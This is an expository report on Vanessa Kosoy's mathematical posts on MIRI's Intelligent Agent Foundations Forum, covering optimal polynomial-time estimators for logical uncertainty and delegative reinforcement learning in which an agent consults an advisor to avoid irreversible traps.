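# Vanessa Kosoy's optimal predictors and learning-theoretic posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

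## Logical uncertainty and the forum where Kosoy took it up

Between 2015 and 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a long series of mathematical posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI ran the forum for technical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The early posts, published under the name Vadim Kosoy, use computational complexity theory to study logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that logic or computation already determines but that takes too many resources to work out. From 2017 she turned to agents that learn by acting, and to how such an agent can avoid mistakes it cannot undo. Both lines of work contributed to her learning-theoretic research agenda of 2018 and then to infra-Bayesianism, a theory in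 which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and an agent judges its actions by their worst-case expected value.

### Why a settled question gets probability 0 or 1

In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner assigns weights to the ways the world might be, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it holds. A coin can land heads in some worlds and tails in others, but a number has the same factors in every world, so the statement that it is prime has probability 1 or 0. The same result follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the theorem, however long its shortest proof. Logicians call this assumption logical omniscience.

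*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a black box to illustrate the problem of logical uncertainty. A ball goes into the box, and an extremely complicated machine inside drops it into one of two chutes. Probability theory works well for someone who is uncertain because they don't know which machine is in the box. But someone who has the full blueprint and no time to trace the ball's path is also uncertain, and standard theory treats that person as already knowing which chute the ball will come out of.

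Kosoy's own example is a bet. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine a car passing with the licence plate 7614829. A friend who is plainly guessing wagers that the number is composite, and offers ten to one. Nobody on the pavement can test a seven-digit number for primality, but some mental arithmetic is possible. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers near N is prime, which here gives 1/ln(7614829), or about 0.063. The number is also odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that sum to 37, so 2, 5 and 3 do not divide it. Throwing out the even numbers removes half of all candidates and practically no primes, which doubles the density of primes among those that remain. Throwing out the multiples of 3 and of 5 raises it by further factors of 3/2 and 5/4:

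0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy and Appel give 22% because they round the first factor to 0.06 early on. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance of a prime exceeds 1/11, about 9%. The three small checks raise the chance from below that threshold to above it. In fact, 7614829 is 271 × 28099, so the bet loses.

The 24% estimate was still reasonable. A more patient walker could have gone on to divide by 7, 11, 13 and so on, growing steadily more confident that the number was prime. Once all 57 primes below 271 had failed to divide it, the same kind of estimate would be a little above 60%. Dividing by 271 would then reduce the estimate to zero. Each figure is reasonable for someone who has done only that much work.

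### Scoring a family of questions

Such an estimate is reasonable only when judged over many numbers of the same kind. For 7614829 alone, which is composite, the best estimate of the probability that it is prime is 0, and a program that prints 0 for every input would give that answer.

The Brier score makes this exact. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the true answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. Take numbers of about this size that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, and suppose that a fraction p of them are prime. Someone who always answers q scores

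p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

on average. The second term vanishes only when q equals p, so the best constant answer is the true frequency. With p = 0.237, the scores come out as follows.

| Constant answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.237 | 0.181 |
| 0.063 | 0.211 |
| 0 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 |

More work improves the score. Someone who also checks divisibility by 7 can answer 0 for the multiples of 7 and about 0.276 for the rest, which lowers the score to roughly 0.171. A full primality test lowers it to zero. The probability thus depends on the family of questions and the amount of effort allowed, a point MIRI's *New paper* (2016) also stresses in presenting Kosoy's framework.

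Much earlier work had instead attached probabilities to individual sentences of formal logic. Kosoy and Appel doubt that every sentence deserves one. A bet on the licence plate can be settled by a computation of known length. A bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) is harder to settle, because no finite search can rule out a counterexample. It is hard to see what would ever settle a bet on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. So Kosoy and Appel start from what this report will call a distributional estimation problem, which consists of a family of questions with numerical answers and probability distributions that give how likely each question is to come up.

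### Terms from complexity theory and reinforcement learning

A budget of effort can be defined using complexity theory, which Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes as the study of the resources, such as time, memory and randomness, needed to solve computational problems. The field usually counts an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Testing whether a number is prime is easy by this standard, since a polynomial-time test has existed since 2002. The licence plate question is too hard for mental arithmetic, but Kosoy's theory is really about questions that are too hard for efficient algorithms as well.

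Classical complexity theory mostly concerns the worst case, where an algorithm must succeed on every input. In average-case complexity, the inputs come from a probability distribution, and an algorithm may fail on rare ones but must still give exact answers on most. Kosoy and Appel use the same setting but accept a probability instead of an exact answer for each input, and score it by squared error.

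They also allow advice, a string that is given to the algorithm and depends on the size of the questions but not on the particular question. For seven-digit licence plates, the figure 0.237 could be advice. A short string cannot hold the answers for all the plates, so advice of limited length does not make the problem trivial. Allowing it is still generous, because nobody has to explain how to compute the string.

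A reader of Kosoy's early forum draft, *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty draft*, worried that her definitions might cover no interesting problems, and asked for something like the digits of π. Kosoy and Appel offer a conditional answer based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, though nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. If one does, there are yes-or-no questions with settled answers for which no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than always assigning probability 1/2.

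The posts from 2017 onwards draw on reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described the classical version as an agent with an input channel and an output channel, and no physical world. The standard environment is a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start.

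Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons each round. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It loses at most one round's reward finding out, which hardly matters over a thousand rounds. Now suppose the bad button permanently wrecks the robot. The robot has even odds of pressing it first, so its expected regret is half of the total available reward, however long the game lasts and however clever the robot is. The wrecked state is a trap, meaning the agent can no longer achieve the best long-run reward from there. Kosoy got around traps by letting the agent delegate some of its choices to an advisor.

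### MIRI's forum

MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty came from its concern with machines more capable than their designers. *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, gives the example of a system that considers rewriting itself. The system can read the new program, but has to judge what it will do without being able to run through every situation it might meet. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

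The agenda paper by Soares and Fallenstein split the work on logical sentences into two problems. A reasoner with limited powers of deduction has to keep its probabilities roughly consistent with one another, and it needs a sensible prior. Neither problem had a satisfactory solution. For example, Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it. A commenter under the LessWrong announcement of the 2015 report suggested a more modest approach, which was to fix a length k, efficiently estimate the chance that a sentence has a proof no longer than k and the chance that its negation does, and divide the first estimate by the sum of the two. This replaces an open-ended question about truth with two questions that a finite, though enormous, search could settle.

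MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. According to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), the aim was to work on foundations that would still hold for a machine better at solving problems than its developers. The LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), also drew the more mundane explanation that academics sent to LessWrong had wondered why the decision theory sat next to posts on polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. The new site discouraged non-technical philosophising and general machine learning news.

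That last restriction annoyed some people. One commenter argued that real AI systems would look nothing like the idealised agents with unlimited computing power that MIRI studied, and that theory does best when it advances alongside engineering. A commenter who worked for MIRI replied that the unlimited case is easier and worth solving first, but conceded that logical uncertainty becomes a much harder problem when a solution has to be scaled down. Kosoy's early work falls between these positions. It is as abstract as anything on the forum, but its definitions include limits on computation from the start. That might not satisfy the first commenter, since an algorithm can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use.

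The forum lasted a little over three years. Arnold (2018) explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the site was hard to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers, and that agent foundations had become one of several approaches to alignment. Its replacement, the AI Alignment Forum, launched on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) said in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that his team was working with MIRI to import all the old content and redirect the old web addresses. Kosoy's posts are now on the new forum.

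### The Benford test

The most concrete problem in logical uncertainty on the forum in 2015 came from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who joined MIRI's full-time research team that December. He wanted to judge a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by letting it run forever and seeing whether its answers become good. As he discusses in a passage that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes, a program can pass this test without ever making a sensible guess, because searching through all possible proofs will eventually get every provable sentence right. Garrabrant's remedy was to make the questions harder as the program gets more time, so that it can never keep up by searching for proofs.

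His questions concern first digits. By Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and about 5% with 9. For powers of 3, this is a theorem. The number 3ᵐ starts with 1 exactly when the fractional part of m × log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2), and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀(3) is irrational.

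Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, apply this to a sequence of powers of 3 that quickly become too large to compute. The first term is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. Nobody is ever likely to learn the third term's first digit. A program that runs within a set time limit passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" converges to log₁₀(2), about 0.301, as n grows.

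A program with 0.301 written into it passes, so the challenge is to pass by a general method. The answer also depends on the unproved assumption that these powers of 3 follow Benford's law and that no quick computation can pick out a subsequence where a leading 1 is more or less common. The version in Garrabrant's forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test* (2015) has such a subsequence. Its nth number is built from n, and whenever n is a power of 10, the result is also a power of 10 and so starts with a 1. The right answer is 1 for those cases and 0.301 for the others.

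Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no quick test can separate it from the tosses of a coin with bias p. Let a program W, written in K(W) bits, pick out some of the sentences, and let r be the fraction of true ones among the first m it picks. For some constant c, every such program must satisfy

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

which is about as much drift as real coin tosses would show. The generalised Benford test requires the probabilities to converge to p on every irreducible pattern. The paper gives an algorithm that passes, by searching for a simple class that contains the sentence and checking that no quickly recognisable subclass has a different frequency. Its running time rules out any practical use, and the authors made no attempt to have its probabilities obey the usual axioms in the limit.

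The Benford test also doesn't apply to many questions. The licence-plate numbers do not form an irreducible pattern, because a program that picks out the multiples of 7 finds no primes among them. Each further division improves the guess a little, but the test sets no standard for how good the guess should be. Kosoy's criterion sets one by comparing an algorithm's squared error with that of every efficient rival on the same family of questions. It also covers Garrabrant's irreducible patterns. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* (Kosoy, 2015) translates these patterns into complexity theory and proves that her predictors are close to a constant on them.

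## Optimal predictors and polynomial-time estimators, 2015–2017

Kosoy's criterion applies to one family of questions at a time. Write f(x) for the true answer to question x, and n for the size parameter, so that each n has its own distribution over questions. An efficient algorithm P is optimal if every efficient rival Q satisfies

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(n)

where E averages over the questions of size n and over any coin tosses the algorithms make. For yes-or-no questions, the left side is P's Brier score. The inequality needs the slack ε because a rival can always store the right answers for a few sizes. Kosoy's successive definitions differ mainly in how small ε has to be, and in how much advice and randomness P and Q may use.

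### How small the error has to be

The first version of optimal predictors required ε to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ for every fixed d. In *Quasi-optimal predictors*, Kosoy required only that ε tend to zero, and remarked in the comments that it was embarrassing not to have noticed such a simple change earlier.

The weaker definition covers some problems that have no optimal predictor. Suppose each question comes with a difficulty m, drawn with probability roughly proportional to 1/m², and that only a brute-force search of 2ᵐ steps does better than a coin toss. An algorithm with nᶜ steps can answer the questions up to difficulty c log₂ n, and the share left over is proportional to 1/(c log₂ n). Doubling c halves that share, so for any polynomial-time algorithm, another does better by an amount of order 1/log n. That amount tends to zero but is not negligible, so the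 problem has quasi-optimal predictors but no optimal one. Kosoy gave an example of this kind based on a one-way function. Under the weaker definition, some theorems require a quantity to stay below a constant, where before it only had to stay below a polynomial.

In *Optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy separated the size of the question from the computing time. A scheme has a second parameter, k, for the time budget, and runs in time polynomial in both n and k. Its estimate for a given question can improve as k grows, just as the licence plate estimate improved with each further division. In 2016, Kosoy and Appel brought all these versions into one framework and renamed them optimal polynomial-time estimators. A journal version followed in 2020. The framework lets the error space, the set of error functions that count as small, be chosen for each theorem.

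### Orthogonality

Kosoy and Appel motivate a second form of the definition with a picture from geometry. Treat functions on the questions as vectors, with E[fg] as the inner product of f and g. The efficient algorithms form something like a flat subspace, and the true answer f usually lies outside it. The nearest point of a subspace is the foot of the perpendicular, so the error P − f should be at right angles to everything in the subspace:

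E[(P − f)S] ≈ 0 for every efficient, bounded S.

To see why, suppose E[(P − f)S] = c, where c ≠ 0. Replacing P with P − tS changes the mean squared error by −2tc + t²E[S²]. The best choice, t = c/E[S²], lowers the error by c²/E[S²]. If no efficient predictor can lower the error by more than ε, then c² is at most ε·E[S²], so c is at most of order √ε.

Someone who answers 0.237 for every licence plate number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 fails this test. Let S be 1 on the multiples of 7 and 0 elsewhere. About one in seven of these plate numbers is a multiple of 7, and none of those multiples is prime, so c is 0.237/7, or about 0.034. The correction lowers the answer on those multiples to zero and improves the score by about 0.008.

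Deriving orthogonality from least error weakens the error bound from ε to √ε and requires a little advice, because the corrected algorithm has to know t. The reverse derivation doesn't weaken the bound or require advice. Kosoy and Appel also let S depend on P's output, which turns the condition into a game where an opponent sees the estimate and bets that it is too high or too low. No efficient opponent can gain more than a vanishing amount on average.

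### A question whose best estimate is 1/2

Let g be a one-to-one one-way function, and let x and y be random n-bit strings. Given g(x) and y, the problem is to decide whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, the third position is the only one where both have a 1, so the answer is yes. Because g is one-to-one, g(x) and y determine the answer, but Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient algorithm can guess it with probability noticeably above 1/2. A bit with this property is called a hard-core predicate.

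It follows that the constant 1/2, with a Brier score of 1/4, is an optimal estimator. If some efficient Q scored 1/4 − δ, an efficient algorithm could guess "yes" with probability equal to Q's output. The guess would be wrong with probability E|Q − f|, which is at most the square root of the Brier score, and √(1/4 − δ) is at most 1/2 − δ. It would therefore be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, which contradicts Goldreich and Levin's theorem if δ is larger than negligible.

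The same example shows that estimators do not automatically carry over from one problem to another. In an easier version of the problem, x itself is public. Replacing x with g(x) turns each easy question into a hard one with the same answer, and average-case complexity theory accepts this as a reduction. But the constant 1/2 is a poor estimator for the easy problem, which anyone can solve exactly by counting. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an efficient algorithm can sample the original questions that lead to a given translated question, which here would mean inverting g. Their stricter reductions preserve optimality, and important classes still have complete problems, to which every other problem in the class reduces.

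### Parallels with probability theory

Kosoy and Appel argue that these estimates deserve to be called probabilities because they obey counterparts of the usual laws.

If P's estimate lies between a and b on a fraction α of the questions, and the definition allows enough advice, the average true answer to those questions lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). Calibration is therefore weak for rare groups of questions. When ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.01 for a group containing every question and 0.1 for a group containing one in a hundred.

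Additivity follows from orthogonality. If P₁ and P₂ estimate the chances of two mutually exclusive events, P₁ + P₂ estimates the chance that one of them holds, since the errors add and each is orthogonal to every S. As with ordinary conditional probability, dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimator for L on the questions where M holds. Its error bound grows in proportion to 1/Pr(M).

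Products are harder, because Kosoy and Appel must first define independence for answers that are already settled. They handle the case where the first answer depends only on part of the question, and anyone who has that part can efficiently generate the rest together with the second answer, or an unbiased estimate of it. Learning the real second answer then gives no useful information about the first, since an efficient algorithm could have produced equally good examples on its own. Under these conditions, the product of the two estimators is optimal for the product of the answers. For example, the estimated probability that two separate hard-core bits are both 1 is 1/4, the same as the probability that two fair coins both land heads.

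Optimal estimators are also essentially unique. If P and Q both satisfy the orthogonality condition for the same problem, then P − Q is an efficient test. So E[(P − f)(P − Q)] and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] are both close to zero, and subtracting the second from the first gives E[(P − Q)²] ≈ 0. This is why the predictors pass Kosoy's version of the Benford test. On an irreducible pattern with probability p, no efficient test correlates with f − p, so the constant p is optimal, and every other optimal predictor must be close to it.

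### Why an estimator with advice always exists

Proving that an algorithm is optimal usually means proving that no efficient algorithm does better, which complexity theorists can rarely do. Kosoy avoided this difficulty by supplying the best program as advice. In *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* (Kosoy, 2015), the advice is the program of at most log k bits that has the least error when run for k steps, and the estimator runs that program. This works for any family of questions, including undecidable ones, although the advice may be uncomputable.

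A rival may beat the estimator by taking k² steps, or k¹⁰, where the estimator takes k. Let e(k) be the lowest score achievable in k steps. Always answering 1/2 scores 0.25, so e starts no higher than that and can fall by 0.01 or more at most 25 times. If k is squared repeatedly, the estimator is therefore within 0.01 of a rival that takes k² steps at all but at most 25 of the stages.

The general proof measures budgets by ln ln k. Squaring k adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to this quantity, whether the budget goes from a thousand to a million or from a million to a trillion. Raising k to the power c adds ln c. The gain from the larger budget is e(k) − e(kᶜ), and when one adds up these gains along the ln ln k scale, nearly everything cancels. What remains is at most ln c times the largest value of e. A step from k to k + 1 covers about 1/(k ln k) of the scale, which explains the weights in Kosoy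 and Appel's condition on the error:

Σ ε(n, k)/(k log k) ≤ M · log log p(n)

for some constant M and polynomial p, with the sum over all k from 2 upwards. The right side grows slowly with n because the rival's running time may depend on n as well as on k. The weights alone have an infinite sum, so ε has to be small over most of the scale.

The error need not be small at any particular budget, however. A commenter on *Optimal predictor schemes* asked how fast the budget must grow with the size of the question, n, for the error to vanish. Kosoy replied that no rate of growth is enough, because a much better program might become available just above whatever budget one picks for each n. The theorem bounds only an average over budgets on the ln ln scale, taken up to a limit that outgrows every quasi-polynomial (2 raised to a fixed power of log n). Kosoy and Appel show that a function computable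 in quasi-polynomial time counts as fully known by this standard.

That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a good estimate from a real computer. Squaring a budget of 2 steps 25 times gives a number with about ten million digits, so the exceptions the theorem permits could cover every budget anyone will ever have.

### Learning the estimator from samples

For some problems, an algorithm can find a good program without advice. Kosoy and Appel call a problem samplable if an efficient procedure can produce questions together with answers that are right on average. They compare it to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers and the candidate cannot easily find them, although both have limited computing power. In the hard-core bit problem, for example, the examiner picks x first, works out the answer, and publishes only g(x) and y.

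*Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* introduced the construction, which resembles a universal search procedure due to Leonid Levin. In the later paper it goes as follows:

1. Generate sample questions with answers. Their number grows as the square of log k.
2. Run every program of at most log k bits on all of the samples, for k steps each.
3. Choose the program with the least squared error and run it on the real question.

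The resulting estimator is optimal even against estimators with logarithmic advice, and it needs no advice if the sampler needs none. Kosoy and Appel connect this to a standard result in learning theory that a learner with enough samples does about as well as the best hypothesis in its class. Here the hypotheses are programs of at most log k bits, so their number is roughly proportional to k and the whole search takes polynomial time.

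The search runs in polynomial time, but it can still take a long time. For yes-or-no questions and a budget of a million steps, the paper's formulas give a maximum program length of 19 bits and a sample size of 722. There are about a million programs within that length, and finding the best one could take nearly 10¹⁵ steps.

It is also not obvious which natural problems are samplable. Kosoy describes the class as an average-case analogue of the problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. The forum post gave examples for an early version of the class, but Kosoy later deleted them because they were wrong.

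### Problems with no advice-free estimator

Some problems have no advice-free optimal estimator. One example is a problem whose answer depends only on the size n of the question, when no efficient algorithm can compute that answer from n. An estimator given the answer as one bit of advice gets a perfect score. An advice-free optimal estimator must match any estimator that uses a fixed number of advice bits, because there are only finitely many possible advice strings and each gives an advice-free estimator to compare against. It would therefore have to be nearly perfect without advice, which would require an efficient way to compute the answer from n.

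Kosoy and Appel apply this to the complete problem for SampNP, the class of NP problems with efficiently sampled inputs. This problem has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice, but none without advice if some unary language in NP cannot be decided in randomized quasi-polynomial time. A unary language has one yes-or-no question for each whole number, and the algorithm receives the number as a row of that many 1s. They leave open whether advice of constant length would be enough.

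A quasi-polynomial algorithm for an NP-complete problem, such as the logic problem 3-SAT, would refute the assumption. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) steps would not refute it, because that number still grows much faster than any quasi-polynomial.

### Induction, games and counterfactuals

One application is a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter ones, and no algorithm can compute it. In Kosoy's version, each question is the first n bits of output from a random program run for a random length of time, and the answer is the next bit. Running random programs generates such questions along with their answers, so the search over short programs applies. Kosoy thought it likely that the resulting predictor would also be optimal for any random source that produces its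 nth bit in quasi-polynomial time, but had not worked out the details of a proof.

In games, players have to predict one another, so the right answer depends on the estimators themselves, whereas the earlier existence theorems assume a fixed f. In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, Kosoy proved new existence theorems for such reflective systems, using a fixed-point theorem and random advice. Kosoy then applied them to players who follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects while holding the other players' behaviour fixed. Their strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium for bounded players, meaning that no player with somewhat smaller resources could do noticeably better by switching. A commenter found the theorems hard to follow, but thought the approach would be a better basis than reflective oracles, an earlier tool for modelling players with unlimited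 computing power.

Another application is estimating what would follow from a false condition. In classical logic a falsehood implies everything, so there is no sensible answer to what would follow if a particular false theorem were true. An agent faces a similar problem when it considers an action that its own program rules out. Kosoy and Appel show that estimates conditional on a falsehood can still be well defined, provided the falsehood is hard enough to detect.

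Let R be an optimal estimator for a condition L, and let P and Q be two optimal estimators for f on the questions where L holds. By uniqueness, P and Q nearly agree on those questions. Since (P − Q)² is an efficient test, orthogonality lets us replace the truth value of L with R, so E[R(P − Q)²] is also small. If R never falls below some positive constant, then P and Q nearly agree on all the questions, including those where L is false. For example, if L is the condition that a hard-core bit is 1, R is 1/2 everywhere. The error bound gets worse as L becomes rarer or easier to rule out, so the result does not help with a falsehood that the agent can easily recognise.

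### Comparison with logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues published a different theory, logical induction, in September 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on sentences of formal logic, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This resembles Kosoy and Appel's game against an opponent who bets on the direction of the error, but the traders bet over an unending sequence of days, while their opponent bets on random questions of a given size.

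Logical induction covers many more questions because it gives every sentence a price, even one that the axioms neither prove nor refute. These prices converge to consistent probabilities. It needs no distribution over questions and no sampler. But its guarantees hold in the limit, with no general bound on how long a trader can keep profiting, and the algorithm that satisfies the logical induction criterion is much slower than polynomial time.

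Kosoy and Appel's estimators run in polynomial time and satisfy an explicit inequality on their average error. They need a family of questions with a known distribution, and either a sampler or advice that may be impossible to compute. Logical induction, unlike Kosoy's theory, gives a probability for a single sentence such as the continuum hypothesis. Kosoy's theory gives the more specific guarantee when there are many similar questions and a way to generate solved examples, although the guarantee holds only as an average over time budgets.

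## Learning to avoid irreversible mistakes by asking an advisor, 2017–2019

An optimal estimator may be badly wrong on some questions as long as its average error is small. An agent that acts has less room for error, because one wrong choice can make it lose everything it could have gained afterwards. In 2017 Kosoy began to study what such an agent needs in order to learn without making an irreversible mistake.

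### Why an agent cannot find the traps by itself

The robot that had to choose between two buttons, one of which would wreck it, could expect to lose half of the total reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the same problem using two environments. In the first, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, and action *b* leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Choosing at random does not help, because an agent that starts by taking action *a* with probability *p* loses everything with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second, for an average of one half.

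Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or compare it only with the best it could still do from its current state. Under that comparison, an agent that permanently disables itself in the first episode has no further regret in the second, because no agent could do better from that state. Algorithms designed for such bounds keep experimenting, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or when controlling a spaceship.

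A Bayesian agent can also be too cautious. If it gives enough weight to the possibility that an untried action is a trap, it never tries the action, even when the action is the best available. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia".

Kosoy's solution was to give the agent an advisor who already knows where the traps are. J. Clouse had studied a similar setup, called "ask for help", in 1997, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it.

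### An advisor who knows the reward

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy lets the agent delegate any round to an advisor, who then chooses an action that the agent can see. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward. The agent never observes the reward, so it has to infer what is worth doing from the advisor's actions.

A number t sets how far ahead the agent plans. A reward n rounds away counts e^(−n/t) times as much as one now, so rewards much more than t rounds away hardly matter. Kosoy scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Wasting one round then lowers the total by at most about 1/t, while falling into a trap early can lower it by the full 1.

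The advisor may make mistakes, but expensive ones must be rare. Let p(a) be the probability that the advisor takes action a, and let loss(a) be the total reward given up by taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The condition is

p(a) ≤ p_max · e^(−β · loss(a))

where p_max is the probability of the advisor's most likely action, and β measures how rational the advisor is. The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). For a sense of scale, take t = 1,000 and β = 100, which is exactly t^(2/3). An action that wastes one round can be about 90% as likely as the advisor's favourite. An action that leads into a trap can have a probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So the advisor can be careless about small losses but has to be almost perfect about traps.

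Suppose the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Kosoy's proof bounds its average regret by

K · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/t^(1/3)

where K depends on the number of actions and the logarithm of N. Both terms tend to zero as t grows. If β grows in proportion to t, the bound amounts to about t^(2/3) rounds' worth of reward, out of t. The theorem also covers infinite lists of hypotheses, but then it gives no rate.

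The agent in the proof delegates whenever every available action has an expected loss of at least t^(−1/3)/β. A commenter explained the exponent by considering a general threshold of t^(−1/x)/β. The agent would then lose up to t^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone for about t rounds. It would delegate on about t^(2/x) rounds and lose about 1/β on each, because the advisor also makes mistakes. The total losses from acting alone and from delegating both equal t^(2/3)/β when x = 3, and they approach zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

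Kosoy worked through a small case in the comments. One of three actions leads to a trap, one gives no reward and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates for about t^(2/3) of the t rounds, sees which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action from then on. Ignoring constants, it delegates 10% of the time over 1,000 rounds, but 1% over 1,000,000. Delegating forever would be much worse, because the advisor may choose the action with no reward almost half the time.

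This case also shows why β has to grow faster than t^(2/3). With β = 100 and t = 1,000, the advisor might take the good action 52.5% of the time and the useless one 47.5%. In a sample of 100 observations, the advisor would then take the useless action more often than the good one about three times in ten. If β stays equal to t^(2/3), a longer horizon does not improve those odds, because the advisor's preference weakens as fast as the sampling error shrinks.

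The constants are also large. For three actions and six hypotheses, the proof bounds the expected number of delegations by about 323 · t^(2/3), which is less than t only when t exceeds 34 million. For shorter horizons, the theorem does not guarantee fewer than t delegations, though the agent may well do better than the bound.

### Can an advisor who sometimes errs be safe?

A commenter objected that an advisor of this kind takes every action, including fatal ones, with positive probability. An agent that relies on the advisor will therefore fall into a trap with positive probability, and its regret will grow in proportion to time.

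Kosoy replied that this is true of a fixed policy that runs forever, but that her theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each t. The advisor's behaviour also depends on t. As t grows, the probability p(t) of falling into a trap tends to zero, so the expected loss p(t) · t grows more slowly than t.

That answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the demanding assumption that the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon gets longer. Suppose instead that a human advisor makes a fatal mistake once in every 100,000 delegated rounds, whatever the horizon. With t^(2/3) delegations, the chance of disaster is about 0.1% for t = 1,000 and 10% for t = 1,000,000, and disaster is practically certain for t = 1,000,000,000.

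The advisor also has to know the environment, which Kosoy called unrealistic. She showed that an advisor who only has beliefs about it can still be useful. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent learns to do as well as any policy could, judged by the advisor's beliefs. The agent can still fall into a trap that the advisor has no reason to suspect. No better guarantee is possible when neither the agent nor the advisor can tell apart the two environments described at the start of this section.

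### A merely sane advisor

In October 2017 Kosoy published *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, in which the agent observes the reward directly. This let her assume much less about the advisor. An advisor is sane if it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward and, in every state, takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε. But she had to assume that the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

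If the advisor in the three-action example tosses a coin to choose between the two harmless actions, an agent under the 2017 inverse scheme could learn only which action to avoid, since the advisor takes the other two equally often. The agent can now delegate until the advisor happens to take the action that gives a reward of 1. This takes two rounds on average, or ten if the advisor takes that action only a tenth of the time. The agent learns which actions are safe from the advisor's choices, and which of those are worth repeating from the rewards.

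The regret bound grows as n^(3/4) over n rounds, which is weaker than the n^(2/3) bound the inverse scheme achieved with a sufficiently rational advisor. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 rounds' worth of lost reward, compared with 10,000 for the inverse scheme.

### The 2019 algorithm

MIRI announced *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* as a paper for the SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, although its page header labels it a conference paper. Its algorithm combines posterior sampling, an established method, with a rule for when to delegate to the advisor. In posterior sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true. Each of the N hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and all start out equally likely.

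1. At the start of each interval of L rounds, the agent samples a hypothesis and adopts a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action in the current state according to any one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates the probabilities on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice.
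4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

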